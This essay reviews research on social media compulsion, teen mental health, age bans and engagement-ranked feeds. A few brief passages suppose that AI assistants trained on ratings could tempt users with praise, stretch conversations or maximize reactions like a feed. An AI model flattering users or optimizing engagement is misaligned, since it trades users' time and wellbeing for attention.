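People who had spent four weeks off Facebook in the 2018 experiment still asked for most of their original price to stay off for another four. This counts against the view that people use social media mainly out of compulsion, because a month away should weaken a habit, and temptation should influence people less when they name a price in advance. The result is consistent with the finding that poor self-control accounts for a minority of use.

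This result is weaker evidence against the idea that users are trapped, because participants' friends were still on Facebook. Someone who stays only because their friends do could ask for the same $100 to leave as someone who is satisfied with the site. To tell them apart, researchers would need to ask users what they would accept if their friends left too, and preferably then have whole groups leave. The estimates of up to $300 billion a year are open to the same doubt wherever they rest on what individuals would accept to leave on their own.

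The two problems can also make each other worse. If one student stays on Instagram longer than intended, their friends would miss more posts by logging off, which gives them more reason to stay on too. Allcott and colleagues note that their estimates leave out this effect.

### What each explanation requires

Poor self-control makes people worse off when a product is more appealing in the moment than on reflection and makes it easy to continue without deciding to. This doesn't depend on other people using the product, so a person could overuse an assistant in private. A request for a spreadsheet formula has a natural end, but a conversation with a companion app may not, and praise could be as tempting as any video. Researchers could offer people limits on their use of assistants, as they did with phones, and see who keeps the limits. An assistant could also waste people's time without tempting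 them, by taking ten exchanges to settle what it could have settled in one.

A product can trap people only if other people's use harms those who abstain, by enough to make them join something they wish didn't exist. The product doesn't have to be one people use to meet or talk. When Bursztyn and colleagues surveyed 500 Americans about luxury brands, 44% of owners said they would prefer a world without those brands. People who don't use an AI assistant don't miss out on friends' posts, so a trap would need some other source of pressure, such as the fear of falling behind classmates or colleagues who use one.

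## Adolescent mental health

The experiments described so far studied adults, but the fiercest dispute about social media concerns adolescents. Haidt and Rausch (2026), in *Social media is harming adolescents*, divide it into two questions:

- **Product safety.** Does ordinary use of platforms such as Instagram, Snapchat and TikTok substantially raise a young person's risk of anxiety or depression, or regularly expose them to serious dangers such as sexual blackmail?
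- **Historical trends.** Did the spread of always-available social media in the early 2010s contribute substantially to the rise in adolescent mental illness that followed in many Western countries?

They conclude that the products are unsafe and that social media contributed substantially to the rise, though they admit that the historical claim is harder to prove.

Whether social media harms individual teenagers is a separate question from whether it caused a population-wide decline in their mental health. Garden pools, for example, are dangerous for toddlers without explaining any national trend in child health. Felton points out that social media could also have caused a large decline even if a teenager who quits today gains little. In 2024 Mark Zuckerberg told the US Senate that a National Academies report did not support the conclusion that social media had changed adolescent mental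 health at the population level. As Haidt and Rausch point out, that claim is about the historical trend, and the same report has a long chapter on harms to individuals.

### The case and its critics

Haidt and Rausch present their evidence like prosecutors in a civil trial, asking only whether the products are probably unsafe. They think wrongly calling social media dangerous would cost little, since children would merely wait until 16 for an account, while wrongly calling it safe would harm millions. They offer seven lines of evidence, each illustrated here with one example:

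1. Young people's own accounts. In a Pew Research Center survey, 25% of American teenage girls said social media hurts their mental health and 50% said it hurts their sleep.
2. Parents, teachers and clinicians. Meta surveyed more than 1,000 clinicians, and 81% said social media worsens anxiety disorders in their patients.
3. Company documents. Snap, which owns Snapchat, was receiving about 10,000 reports of sexual blackmail a month in 2022.
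4. Correlations. British 14-year-olds who used social media for five or more hours a day were about twice as likely to meet criteria for depression as those who used it for less than one.
5. Longitudinal studies, which follow the same people over time. Among 6,595 Americans aged 12 to 15, heavy use predicted later increases in symptoms such as anxiety and low mood.
6. Experiments. People who cut down their use report fewer symptoms on average, mostly in small trials.
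7. Natural experiments. Mental health worsened after fast internet reached parts of Germany, Italy, Spain and the United States.

The testimony is most convincing about harms that people can see for themselves, such as lost sleep or blackmail by a stranger. Haidt and Rausch compare social media to a food allergy because the effects can appear within minutes and users have many chances to notice them. But depression that develops over several years is less like an allergy, and a teenager or parent who blames Instagram for it may be repeating what they have read.

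Many teenagers in the Pew survey also reported benefits, and 74% said social media makes them feel more connected to their friends' lives. Haidt and Rausch reply that drinkers would report benefits from alcohol too, which would not make it safe for children. That is a fair point about safety, but a government deciding whether a ban would leave teenagers better off should still count the benefits.

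Haidt and Rausch's estimates of scale are rougher than their examples. In an internal Instagram study, 13% of users aged 13 to 15 reported unwanted sexual advances in the previous week. Haidt and Rausch apply that rate to their estimate of 39 million Americans aged 10 to 19 who use any platform, and get 5.7 million victims a week. The correct product is 5.1 million, and the rate among young Instagram users may not hold for a 19-year-old who only watches YouTube. A much smaller number would still be alarming. But sexual blackmail depends mainly on strangers being able to message children, so it is weak evidence against ranking a feed by predicted engagement.

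Candice Odgers, the psychologist whom Haidt and Rausch call their most vocal critic, argued in *Nature* in 2024 that they have cause and effect reversed. She wrote that when studies find links over time, they suggest that young people who already have mental health problems use the platforms more, or differently. Haidt and Rausch answer that the three studies she cited do not support this. One measured emailing and direct messaging instead of time on social media, another mixed age groups and types of screen use, and the third found the pattern she describes only in girls.

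Andrew Przybylski, a psychologist at Oxford, objects to how confidently people make such claims. Przybylski and Vuorre (2025) complain that too much of the discussion relies on unsupported claims from Netflix, Substack and popular books. Lloyd-Hurwitz and Przybylski argue that honesty about what researchers don't know serves policy better than premature certainty. But some critics overstate the views they criticize. Replication Index's *World Happiness, Anglo Youth Decline, & Social Media* accuses Haidt of blaming the decline in wellbeing "nearly entirely" on social media, whereas he and Rausch call it a substantial contributor.

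### Light users and heavy users

The broadest correlational evidence comes from PISA, an international survey of 15-year-olds. In 2022, students in 47 countries reported how long they spent on social media and how satisfied they were with their lives. *World Happiness Report 2026* (Helliwell, Layard et al., 2026) reports that average satisfaction was highest among those who used social media for less than an hour a day. It was lower among non-users and fell as use rose beyond an hour.

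The size of the fall varied by sex and region. Girls in Western Europe who used social media for more than seven hours a day rated their lives almost a full point lower, out of 10, than girls there who used it for less than an hour. The gap was about half as large for girls in the other 35 countries. For boys, it was almost half a point in Western Europe and essentially zero elsewhere.

The averages also don't show a split among the heaviest users. Compared with light users, more of them rated their lives between 0 and 4, but more also gave a perfect 10. This pattern was clearest among boys. Seven hours of daily use may therefore mean different things for different adolescents, such as a large circle of friends for one and isolation for another.

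Helliwell and colleagues do not claim that these figures show causation. They expect the decline would be less steep after accounting for unhappy students who turn to social media. The reported hours are also unreliable. Students' answers for seven online activities added up to more than three times the total they gave elsewhere in the survey, partly because they do several things at once.

A sense of belonging at school had a much stronger link with life satisfaction than social media use did. Helliwell and colleagues compared students near the bottom and top of the range on each measure. For girls in the UK and Ireland, the gain in life satisfaction associated with high rather than low belonging was four times the gain associated with low rather than high social media use. This comparison is also correlational, and unhappiness may itself make students feel that they don't belong.

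Researchers who agree about the data still disagree about whether such links are large. In 2019 Przybylski and the psychologist Amy Orben analyzed surveys of more than 350,000 British and American adolescents. According to Platformer, they found that digital technology use explained 0.4% of the variation in wellbeing, about as much as eating potatoes. Haidt and Rausch object that this average combined girls with boys, social media with other screens, and depression with outcomes such as obedience. Jean Twenge, Haidt and others reanalyzed the data for girls' social media use and symptoms of anxiety and depression. Symptoms were typically about 0.20 standard deviations higher for each additional standard deviation of use, which explains roughly 4% of the variation, ten times the original figure.

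Even a large difference in risk between groups can explain little of the variation between individuals. Suppose a quarter of girls are heavy users and 37% of them are depressed, compared with 14% of other girls. Heavy users then have 2.6 times the other girls' risk, close to the 2.65 that Haidt and Rausch calculate for British girls, yet heavy use explains only about 6% of the variation in who is depressed. The two sides of the debate can therefore quote very different figures for the same girls. Neither figure shows whether social media caused the depression.

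### Following the same pupils

With longitudinal data, researchers can at least check whether social media use or emotional difficulties came first. A University of Manchester team surveyed 25,600 pupils in England, mostly aged 12 to 15, each autumn from 2021 to 2023. The pupils reported how many hours they spent on social media on a typical weekday and answered ten questions about worry, sadness, loneliness and similar difficulties.

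The researchers compared each pupil with that pupil's own usual level. For example, if a girl who normally spends two hours a day on social media spent four in the autumn of 2021, they checked whether her difficulties in the autumn of 2022 were worse than was normal for her. This removes the effect of lasting differences between pupils, such as a poor home or an anxious temperament, that could make some of them both unhappier and heavier users. They found no sign that increased use led to more difficulties a year later, for boys or girls, or when they looked separately at passive scrolling.

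This is good evidence against a large, delayed effect of spending more time than usual on social media, but weaker evidence against other kinds of harm. Platformer points out that a girl might spend the spring comparing herself with influencers, unfollow them, and recover before the autumn survey. The method also can't detect harm that stays constant. If a boy uses TikTok for five hours a day in all three years and is equally unhappy in each, the model treats his unhappiness as part of his usual level. Measuring only hours also doesn't distinguish watching dance videos from watching posts that encourage self-harm.

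Two of the researchers, Qiqi Cheng and Neil Humphrey, nevertheless wrote that banning social media for under-16s was unlikely to affect teenagers' mental health in the long term. Their study can't support this prediction, because no pupil in it experienced a ban, and a ban would also change the habits of a pupil's friends.

American results suggest the opposite. Haidt and Rausch cite research from a large study of brain development in which increases in young adolescents' social media use predicted later increases in depressive symptoms. In other research on the same group, earlier symptoms did not predict later use, which is hard to reconcile with Odgers's account. When the Manchester results appeared, Haidt and Rausch acknowledged them in a note and said they had requested the data.

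Age might explain some of the disagreement. Orben, Przybylski and colleagues reported in 2022 that the link between social media and poor wellbeing was strongest at ages 11 to 13 for girls and 14 to 15 for boys. Girls in the Manchester survey were already near the end of that age range when it began. Haidt and Rausch use the same finding to argue for a minimum age of 16, although Orben and Przybylski are among the researchers most skeptical of their conclusions.

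### When a campus or a town gets connected

Facebook opened to American colleges one group at a time between 2004 and 2006. This created a natural experiment, because students got access at different times for reasons outside their control. Braghieri, Levy and Makarin (2022) compared students' mental health before and after Facebook arrived, using colleges that didn't have it yet to estimate what would have happened without it. Students' symptoms worsened after their college got Facebook.

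Because a whole campus joined Facebook together, this design can capture effects missed by trials in which individuals quit alone. But the students were young adults, and they used Facebook on desktop computers when it was a text-based site. The harm it did them cannot have come from the personalized video feeds that worry parents now.

Studies of fast internet cover younger people and larger populations. Researchers found increases in diagnosed mental disorders in Italy, more diagnoses among Spanish adolescents, especially girls, and worse self-reported mental health in Germany. Haidt and Rausch treat these findings as evidence about social media, which is slow to load without a fast connection. But fast internet also brings games, pornography, online shopping and new jobs. Haidt and Rausch found one study with the opposite result, in which broadband in the United States between 2000 and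 2008 improved wellbeing and reduced suicides. The researchers attributed this mainly to stronger local economies. So the effect of fast internet can depend on what it changes besides social media use.

A newer natural experiment comes from the British campaign Smartphone Free Childhood, which since 2024 has asked parents at the same school to pledge together not to give a child a smartphone before 14. A child without a phone may be left out if all their classmates have one, the kind of trap that Bursztyn and colleagues studied among college students. A joint pledge makes it easier for parents to wait. At one school, smartphone ownership among 10- and 11-year-olds fell from 75% to 12% within a year.

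The economist Gregory Veramendi compared 329 English primary schools where at least a fifth of families had signed with similar schools where fewer than one in twenty had. Veramendi (2026), in *Smartphones and children's mental health*, estimated the effect as:

effect = (change at schools where many parents signed) − (change at matched schools where few did)

Subtracting the second change removes anything that affected both groups, such as a national rise in diagnoses. Schools recorded 2.9 fewer pupils per 1,000 as having social, emotional or mental health needs than they otherwise would have, a reduction of about 8%.

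Teachers who support the campaign might record fewer problems, so Veramendi also examined disability benefits for children with psychiatric conditions, which government caseworkers decide. Claims were about 6% lower in areas with many signers. The reduction was about 9% at ages 5 to 10, when the pledge could still delay a first phone, and 4% at ages 11 to 15, when most children already had one. Autism diagnoses in the schools and depression among local adults hardly changed. This pattern makes better health services a less likely explanation.

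There are still reasons for caution. Two other ways of estimating the effect gave smaller reductions, of 1.7 and 2.0 pupils per 1,000. When Veramendi pretended that the campaign had begun in 2022, benefit claims appeared to fall by 1.2 per 1,000, which could be chance or a sign that these areas were already improving. The effect is also surprisingly large. If only the signers' children benefited, an 8% reduction at a school where a fifth of families signed would require a 40% fall in need among those children. That seems too much for a pledge when most of the youngest children it covered wouldn't have owned a phone yet. Either the new norm also protected children whose parents didn't sign, or parents who sign such pledges changed other things at home too.

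The study is also about phones, which give a seven-year-old games, videos and messages as well as social media. It supports delaying a first smartphone more directly than it supports banning Instagram, and it provides little evidence about how feeds rank posts.

### Why one cause does not fit every country

Young people took up social media almost everywhere, so if it alone caused the decline in their wellbeing, we would expect a decline almost everywhere. Helliwell and colleagues compared how people under 25 rated their lives on a scale from 0 to 10 in 2006–2011 and in 2020–2025.

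| Region | Change in rating | Used social media in past month, 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| United States, Canada, Australia and New Zealand | −0.81 | 96% |
| UK and Ireland | −0.42 | nearly 100% |
| Western Europe | −0.31 | 96% |
| Latin America | +0.26 | 90% |

Young Latin Americans use social media heavily but became happier. Among English-speaking countries, ratings fell by 0.98 points in the United States and Canada but by 0.65 in Australia and New Zealand, so posts in English can't be the whole explanation. Within Canada, the decline was smaller in French-speaking Quebec. Differences in the time teenagers spend online explain little, because a typical American teenager's online habits resemble those of a British or Irish teenager.

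These figures rule out social media as a sufficient cause, but it could still be one of several. It might do more damage where teenagers are already lonely or where a culture encourages them to compare themselves with others. The harm might also have been similar in Latin America but been outweighed by something else, such as rising living standards. Helliwell and colleagues conclude that heavy use is an important part of the explanation in some countries but does not fully explain the decline.

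Haidt and Rausch emphasize surveys that show a wider decline. In PISA, 15-year-olds' life satisfaction fell in 40 of 47 countries and territories between 2015 and 2018, and loneliness at school rose in 34 of 35 countries between 2012 and 2018. The two sets of surveys cover different ages and years, so both may be right. But the choice of survey matters to the argument, because a wider decline fits the social media explanation better than a narrower one.

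Rough arithmetic also suggests that social media cannot account for the whole decline. According to a survey that Haidt and Rausch cite, a quarter of American 13- and 14-year-olds use it for seven or more hours a day. Suppose it lowered each of their ratings by one point, the whole gap between heavy and light users among girls in Western Europe. The average would fall by 0.25 points, less than a third of the fall in the first row of the table. Harm to moderate users would add to this, as would any harm to teenagers whose friends stopped meeting in person.

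Haidt and Rausch make a more alarming calculation from trials in which people cut down on social media. They apply the average gain of 0.22 SD to a wellbeing questionnaire with a mean of 51, an SD of 7 and a threshold of 41 for probable depression. If scores follow a bell curve, 7.7% of people start below the threshold, and a gain of that size for everybody would reduce the share to 5.0%, a fall of about a third. With the 0.06 SD gain from a large trial of adults who left Facebook in 2020, the share would fall only to 6.8%, or by about a ninth. Most of the predicted benefit depends on whether the small trials or the large one better represents the effect on teenagers.

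### Trying restrictions on teenagers

The most common restriction is a school ban on phones during the day. Veramendi reports that such bans had no effect on average mental health in Norwegian middle schools, though girls used less psychological care and bullying fell. A British study found no mental health benefit from school restrictions, and pupils' total daily screen time was almost unchanged under them. These bans may still be worthwhile for learning, but they are a poor test of the effects of using less social media, because pupils can use it more in the evening.

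The UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology has tested restrictions on teenagers' social media use at home. For its *Social Media Intervention Research 2026* (2026), the research firm Savanta conducted 309 interviews with 13- to 17-year-olds and their parents, then interviewed participants again after a month. Some teenagers changed nothing. The others limited each app to 15 minutes a day, gave up social media between 9pm and 7am, or deleted their social media apps.

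Families found the curfew easiest to enforce and most often wanted to keep it. It produced the most consistent reports of better sleep, although many teenagers moved their scrolling to earlier in the evening. Participants broke the 15-minute limit most often and were most likely to call it impractical, particularly when it interrupted conversations. Teenagers who deleted their apps reported better concentration and, after a difficult first week, a sense of calm. They also lost the most contact with friends, many of whom made their weekend plans in Snapchat groups.

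None of this establishes an effect on mental health. Participants described their own experiences, some switched to a restriction they preferred, and nobody monitored their phones. The month included a school holiday with good weather, which could have improved participants' moods. Their friends kept using social media, and DSIT notes that the loneliness some participants felt came from being exceptions, so it might not occur under a rule that applied to everybody.

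A trial led by the Born in Bradford research program should provide better evidence because it randomly assigns restrictions to whole school classes, so pupils' classmates cut down too. In July 2026, DSIT described the results as still forthcoming. If the pupils improve much more than people who quit alone, the result would support the view that experiments on individuals miss most of the harm. If they don't, critics will find it harder to argue that the real benefit appears only when friends leave together.

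### Australia's under-16 ban

Australia has gone furthest in restricting adolescents' access to social media. Since December 2025, its law has required ten platforms, including TikTok, Instagram, Snapchat and YouTube, to take reasonable steps to keep under-16s from having accounts. The British government announced its own under-16 ban in June 2026 and plans to enforce it from 2027. France's National Assembly approved a ban for under-15s in January 2026, and Denmark's government has agreed to legislate.

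Researchers led from the University of Newcastle in Australia surveyed 408 people aged 12 to 17 before Australia's social media ban for under-16s and three months after it began. Xinhua's *Australia's social media ban for under-16s shows limited early impact* (2026) reports that more than 85% of the under-16s were still using restricted platforms. About two-thirds of participants had encountered an age check, but it often only asked them to state their age or submit a photo. Between 15% and 19% said they had used a fake account.

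The ban may have modestly reduced under-16s' use of the platforms. Daily use stayed level at ages 12 and 13 and fell slightly at 14 and 15, while it rose among those over 16, whom the law doesn't cover. Without the ban, the younger group's use might have risen too. Deccan Chronicle's *8 in 10 Australian Teens Still on Social Media* (2026) also reports that the share of children with accounts fell from 52% to 42%. A child without an account can often still watch videos, but the platform has less history to use in predicting what will keep that child watching.

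Headlines such as CP24's *Australia teen social media ban has little impact* (2026) refer to scrolling habits, not mental health. The early evaluations can't show whether leaving social media helps teenagers, because so few of them left. If losing an account improved a child's mental health by 0.2 SD, and one child in ten lost theirs, the average would improve by 0.02 SD, far too little to detect in a survey of 408 people. The evaluations also cover only three months, the same period as the Stanford report discussed in Geraghty and Goldstein's *New Australian Law Restricts Social Media for Kids. Is It Working?* (2026).

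The ban could become a better test if age checks improve. It could be especially useful for studying children who turn 13 under the new law and never open an account, since experiments on quitting leave them out. *Delaying children's first use of social media may protect mental health* (Gilbert, 2026) describes research suggesting that age at first use, parents and schools may matter as much as restricting access. In November 2026, Cardiff University announced a British study of restrictions, which it calls the world's largest of its kind (*Impact of social media restrictions on young people's mental health*, 2026).

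### The Los Angeles verdict

In March 2026 a Los Angeles jury found that negligence by Meta and YouTube was a substantial factor in harming a 20-year-old woman who said she had become addicted to social media as a child. Her lawyers focused on design features such as autoplay because American law shields platforms from liability for what other people post. The jury awarded her $3 million and recommended another $3 million in punitive damages. The judge refused a new trial in June, and ABC News' *YouTube joins Meta in appealing jury verdict over users' social media addiction* (2026) reports that both companies appealed in July. The verdict could influence thousands of similar lawsuits, but it concerns harm to one person and does not estimate how the platforms affect teenagers on average.

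## Whether the ranking objective itself does the harm

The lawyers in the Los Angeles case attacked design features such as autoplay, which an AI assistant trained on ratings doesn't have. But the assistant shares a feed's objective of maximizing predicted reactions, so the precedent is much stronger if that objective made social media users unhappier.

Deactivation experiments can't show whether the ranking itself does the harm, because quitting removes the ranking along with everything else on the platform. A better test keeps people on the platform and changes only what the feed puts first. Researchers have run several such tests, but mostly to study politics, and only some included questions about wellbeing.

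### Switching the algorithm off

The simplest alternative to an engagement-ranked feed shows the newest posts first. Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023), in *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior*, gave such feeds to some consenting Facebook and Instagram users during the 2020 US election. They spent substantially less time on the platforms, so the usual ranking does hold attention. They also saw more political and untrustworthy content, though less uncivil content on Facebook. In surveys up to three months after the experiment began, the researchers detected no change in polarization or political attitudes. They reported results on politics and platform use, but did not estimate the effect on happiness.

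The Niskanen Center's *Are claims that social media polarizes us overblown?* concludes from this research that "we may not be able to blame the algorithm for our polarization". The experiment on X by Gauthier and colleagues is a reason for caution, because switching the algorithm on changed people's opinions but switching it off did not. If an algorithm's effects on mood last after it is switched off, an experiment that switches it off for a few weeks would not reveal the harm.

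Gauthier and colleagues measured wellbeing after seven weeks. People who had switched to the algorithm scored 0.033 SD lower than people who stayed on the chronological feed, and people who had switched away from the algorithm scored 0.010 SD lower than people who kept it. Both differences could easily be due to chance. Judging by the published p-values, switching the algorithm off is unlikely to have raised wellbeing by more than about 0.03 SD, half of what people gained by leaving Facebook in 2020, but switching it on could have lowered wellbeing by as much as 0.10 SD. The second estimate is less precise because only about 1,200 participants had started on the chronological feed.

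The switch also changes which posts appear, not only their order. X's algorithm adds posts from accounts the user doesn't follow. Posts from news organizations appeared 58% less often in algorithmic feeds than in chronological ones, and posts from entertainment accounts 21% more often. A chronological feed is biased too, because it favors whoever posts most. A feed ranked by what users want is a more useful comparison for judging the engagement objective.

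### Ranking by what users say they want

Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) made that comparison on Twitter in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*. Over two weeks in February 2023, they recruited 806 users and collected the top ten tweets from each user's algorithmic feed, plus the ten newest from accounts the user followed. Participants rated all the tweets in random order, reporting what emotions the author was expressing, how the tweet made them feel, and whether they wanted to see tweets like it.

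The table gives the differences between the algorithm's tweets and the chronological ones in standard deviations of people's reactions to tweets, so these differences can't be compared with the effects on wellbeing in deactivation experiments.

| | All tweets | Political tweets |
|---|---|---|
| Anger the author expressed | +0.47 | +0.75 |
| Anger the reader felt | +0.27 | +0.37 |
| Reader wants to see tweets like it | +0.06 | −0.18 |

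The algorithm's tweets also made readers slightly sadder and more anxious, but happier too, by 0.12 SD. The researchers had expected the tweets to make readers less angry, sad and anxious, because they reasoned that a company that tests whether users come back would end up with a feed that makes people feel good. This was the only one of their five main hypotheses that failed.

Users slightly preferred the algorithm's choices overall, but on politics it picked angrier tweets that they wanted less. Critics who say that engagement ranking ignores what people want are therefore only partly right, and their case is stronger on politics.

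Milli and colleagues then built a third timeline from the ten tweets that each user most wanted to see. It contained more happiness and less anger, sadness and anxiety than the engagement timeline. It was also less partisan and less hostile, but almost entirely because it dropped tweets from the user's political opponents and attacks on the user's own side. Attacks on the other side remained about as common.

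So asking people what they want introduces a bias of its own, towards hearing from their own side. The researchers found a partial remedy. Users could only answer yes, no or indifferent, which left many tweets tied. When the researchers broke ties in favor of tweets without hostility to the other side, the timeline became much less hostile and did not tilt further towards the reader's own side. This added a goal that users hadn't expressed.

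The third timeline was exploratory and used about twenty tweets per person, half of them already selected for engagement. A platform choosing from thousands of tweets might find civil ones from opponents that people would welcome. The study also recorded reactions to single tweets and didn't measure wellbeing, so we can't tell whether months of a feed ranked this way would make anyone happier.

### Reordering hostile posts

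*Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024) reports two experiments with 1,256 American Democrats and Republicans who used X in a desktop browser during the summer of 2024. A language model flagged political posts that expressed at least four of eight attitudes, including hostility to the other party and support for political violence. These posts made up about 11% of participants' feeds. After three days without changes, a browser extension changed the order of the feeds for seven days. In one experiment it moved flagged posts far down, which cut exposure to them by 91%. In the other it added more of them, which raised exposure by 23%.

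People who saw fewer hostile posts warmed to the other party by 2.1 degrees on a 100-degree scale, and people who saw more cooled by 2.5 degrees. The researchers also put short questions about emotions into the feed. With fewer hostile posts, anger fell by 5 points out of 100 and sadness by about 4, and with more hostile posts both rose by similar amounts. But the researchers found no significant effect on the emotions participants reported when they looked back on their week of social media in a survey after the experiment. They did not measure general wellbeing.

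This is nearly the reverse of the 2018 Facebook experiment, in which people who quit judged the month better afterward but hardly felt different from moment to moment. The contrast gives some reason to doubt that relief from angry posts explains the benefit of quitting, although the two experiments covered different platforms.

Hiding nine in ten hostile posts also had no measurable effect on how often people opened X, how long they stayed or how much they reposted. Hostile political posts attracted no more engagement than moderate political ones, though politics in general attracted more than other subjects. These results are some evidence against the popular account that feeds promote hostility because it holds attention best.

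A later experiment lasted six months. Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, used a browser extension to change the Facebook, X and Reddit feeds of American adults around the 2024 election. They randomly assigned 9,386 people to the platforms' usual ranking or to one of five alternatives:

- Move up posts and comments that show qualities such as compassion, curiosity and reasoning.
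- Do the same, and also move down insults and outrage.
- Replace some political posts with ones that defy stereotypes about Democrats and Republicans.
- Replace political posts with ones that a language model expects both parties to value.
- Add news from reliable outlets across the political spectrum.

The alternatives reduced hostility between the parties by 0.027 SD on average. The researchers measured wellbeing by asking how often in the past two weeks people had felt cheerful, calm and active, woken up rested, and found their days interesting. The average effect on wellbeing was −0.003 SD, with a 95% confidence interval from about −0.04 to 0.03.

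This is weaker evidence than it looks that ranking has little to do with wellbeing, because participants had little exposure to the changed ranking. The extension worked only in desktop browsers, where participants spent about 8.5 minutes a day on the three platforms. For someone who used the platforms for an hour a day in total, mostly on a phone, the extension would have changed about a seventh of what they saw. If a better ranking of the whole hour would raise wellbeing by 0.06 SD, and the effect is proportional to exposure, the experiment would have produced a gain of less than 0.01 SD, far too small to detect.

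The platforms' own algorithms also still chose most of the posts available to the extension. The researchers designed four of the alternatives to reduce polarization and one to improve knowledge of the news, but none to make people happier. Participants' experiences on the platforms, such as meaningful connections and upsetting content, got slightly worse, by 0.038 SD. The decline came mainly from the added news and the posts that defied stereotypes, so content that is good for relations between the parties can evidently be less pleasant to read.

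### Facebook's change of objective in 2018

In January 2018, Mark Zuckerberg, who had taken up Harris's phrase "time well spent", changed the goal he gave Facebook's product managers from helping people find relevant content to helping them interact with friends and family. He cited research finding that passively watching videos was worse for wellbeing than interacting with people. Mosseri (2018), in *Facebook Recently Announced a Major Update to News Feed; Here’s What’s Changing*, described the new feed as "less about consuming media in isolation". But the Los Angeles Times article *Facebook user growth slows, and people are spending less time* (2018) noted that the company had not explained how it would define or measure "time well spent" or "meaningful interactions".

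In *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place*, a Wall Street Journal investigation, Hagey and Horwitz (2021) reported that internal documents described a points system for what Facebook called meaningful social interactions. A like earned one point, an emoji reaction or a reshare without text earned five, and a significant comment, message or reshare earned 30. Facebook then adjusted the points according to whether the people involved were friends, members of the same group or strangers.

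In effect, the company replaced one kind of engagement with another. Axios' *Media Trends* described the plan at the time as a move from measuring time spent to measuring engagement such as comments. A warm comment and a furious one earn the same points. A graduation photograph with 300 likes and 5 comments would earn 450 points before any adjustment, while a political post with 20 likes and 20 angry comments would earn 620.

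Keeping users was a motive alongside wellbeing. Comments, likes and reshares had fallen through 2017, and staff feared that users would eventually leave. In an internal training video, one employee gave a reason the two aims might coincide: "People will probably leave the app if it's bad for them".

Early in 2018, Zuckerberg announced that people were spending 50 million fewer hours a day on Facebook, a fall of about 5%, or roughly two minutes a day for each daily user. Reuters' *Facebook forecasts rising ad sales despite dip in usage* explained that the fall happened at the end of 2017, before the January announcement, and that Facebook attributed it to showing fewer viral videos. The points system therefore cannot have caused it. The number of daily users rose over the same quarter, from 1.37 to 1.4 billion (WGBH, *We're Spending Less Time on Facebook and Mark Zuckerberg Says That's Great*,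 2018).

The new ranking had some of the intended effect. According to one memo, users found posts from close connections more meaningful than posts from distant acquaintances. But when Facebook's data scientists surveyed users repeatedly in the summer of 2018, many thought their feeds had got worse. Other researchers at the company found that publishers and political parties were turning to outrage because it earned comments and reshares. One Polish party's social media team estimated that the change had shifted its posts from 50% negative to 80% negative.

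These accounts come from people with an interest in blaming Facebook. Jonah Peretti, the chief executive of BuzzFeed, complained to Facebook that it was rewarding divisive posts just after BuzzFeed's traffic had fallen by 13%. Still, the accounts point to an effect that a browser extension cannot reproduce, because changing the feeds of a few thousand volunteers doesn't give people a reason to write different posts the way changing everybody's feed does.

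### The angry emoji

*Five points for anger, one for a 'like'* (Merrill and Oremus, 2021), a Washington Post article also based on internal documents, traces the history of one of the weights. From 2017 Facebook counted each emoji reaction, including the angry face, as five likes. In 2019 its data scientists found that angry reactions were much more frequent on misinformation, toxic posts and low-quality news. Several times that year, staff proposed reducing the weight, and managers turned them down. In September 2020 Facebook cut it to zero. Users then saw less misinformation and less disturbing content, and were as active on the site as before.

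The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, objected that people used the "love" reaction 25 to 30 times as often as the "angry" one. In a typical week, users clicked "angry" 429 million times, "love" 11 billion times and "like" 63 billion times. At five points for each emoji, "angry" would supply less than 2% of the points from the three. This is a good objection to the idea that angry reactions shaped the whole feed, but a weaker defense of the five-point weight, because angry reactions were concentrated on the worst posts, and those posts became less common once the reactions stopped counting.

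Facebook spokesman Andy Stone responded, "Is a ranking change the source of the world's divisions? No", and pointed out that some partisan divisions had been growing for decades before Facebook existed. Lars Backstrom, who oversaw the ranking, said that people will find ways to exploit any optimization and that a team at the company worked to limit this. But Hagey and Horwitz report that when this team proposed a broader fix in 2020, Zuckerberg would not launch it if it materially reduced the interactions that the points system counted.

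Zuckerberg said the 2018 change was meant to improve users' wellbeing, but neither newspaper reported any measurement of whether users became happier or unhappier after it. The documents are evidence that a poorly chosen objective can make the content of a feed angrier and less truthful, but they don't show how that affected the average user's life.

### Surveys and longer tests

A platform could instead rank posts by how satisfied people say they are with them. YouTube has long used viewers' survey answers in its recommendations, according to *Re-Ranking News Comments by Constructiveness and Curiosity Significantly Increases Perceived Respect, Trustworthiness* (2024). Surveys also prompted Facebook to start showing less political content in 2021. But engagement remains the main target, Milli and colleagues say, because few users answer surveys. A company can train a model to predict the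 missing answers, but it is then maximizing a prediction again. If users are asked whether they want more posts like the one shown, the feed may also acquire the political bias that appeared on Twitter.

Even a company that cares only about the size of its audience should avoid a feed that users come to regret, if that regret eventually drives them away. Facebook's year-long test of notifications suggests that this can happen, since sending more raised engagement at first but lowered it later. Its tests of the new ranking in August 2018 hint at something similar, because time on the platform fell while the number of daily users mostly rose.

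Stray and colleagues found that their alternative rankings increased use of X by 0.32 minutes a day but reduced use of Facebook by 0.37 minutes and Reddit by 0.2. If X's own ranking already maximized time spent, outsiders with a browser extension should not have been able to increase it. So X could probably change its feed somewhat without losing its audience. More use would not necessarily mean happier users, since people return to a product for many reasons.

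### How much of the harm to assign to the objective

An adult who leaves one platform gains roughly 0.04 to 0.1 SD in wellbeing. The two ranking experiments that measured general wellbeing found no significant effect, and only the one on X changed enough of what people saw to be very informative. If its result also held for Facebook, the ranking would account for at most about half of the 0.06 SD gain from leaving Facebook in 2020, with a best single estimate of zero.

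The harm that followed Facebook's arrival at American colleges also suggests causes other than ranking, since it came before today's personalized feeds. Envy, distraction or the pressure to keep up with friends could explain it, and all three would remain if the ranking changed.

The engagement objective has a clearer effect on what people see and how they feel while reading. On Twitter, ranking by engagement showed users angrier political posts than they wanted. On X, the number of hostile posts in people's feeds changed how angry they were as they scrolled and how they felt about the other party. Facebook's points system gave publishers and politicians a reason to write more hostile posts. These effects are harmful, but researchers have not traced the measured loss of wellbeing to them.

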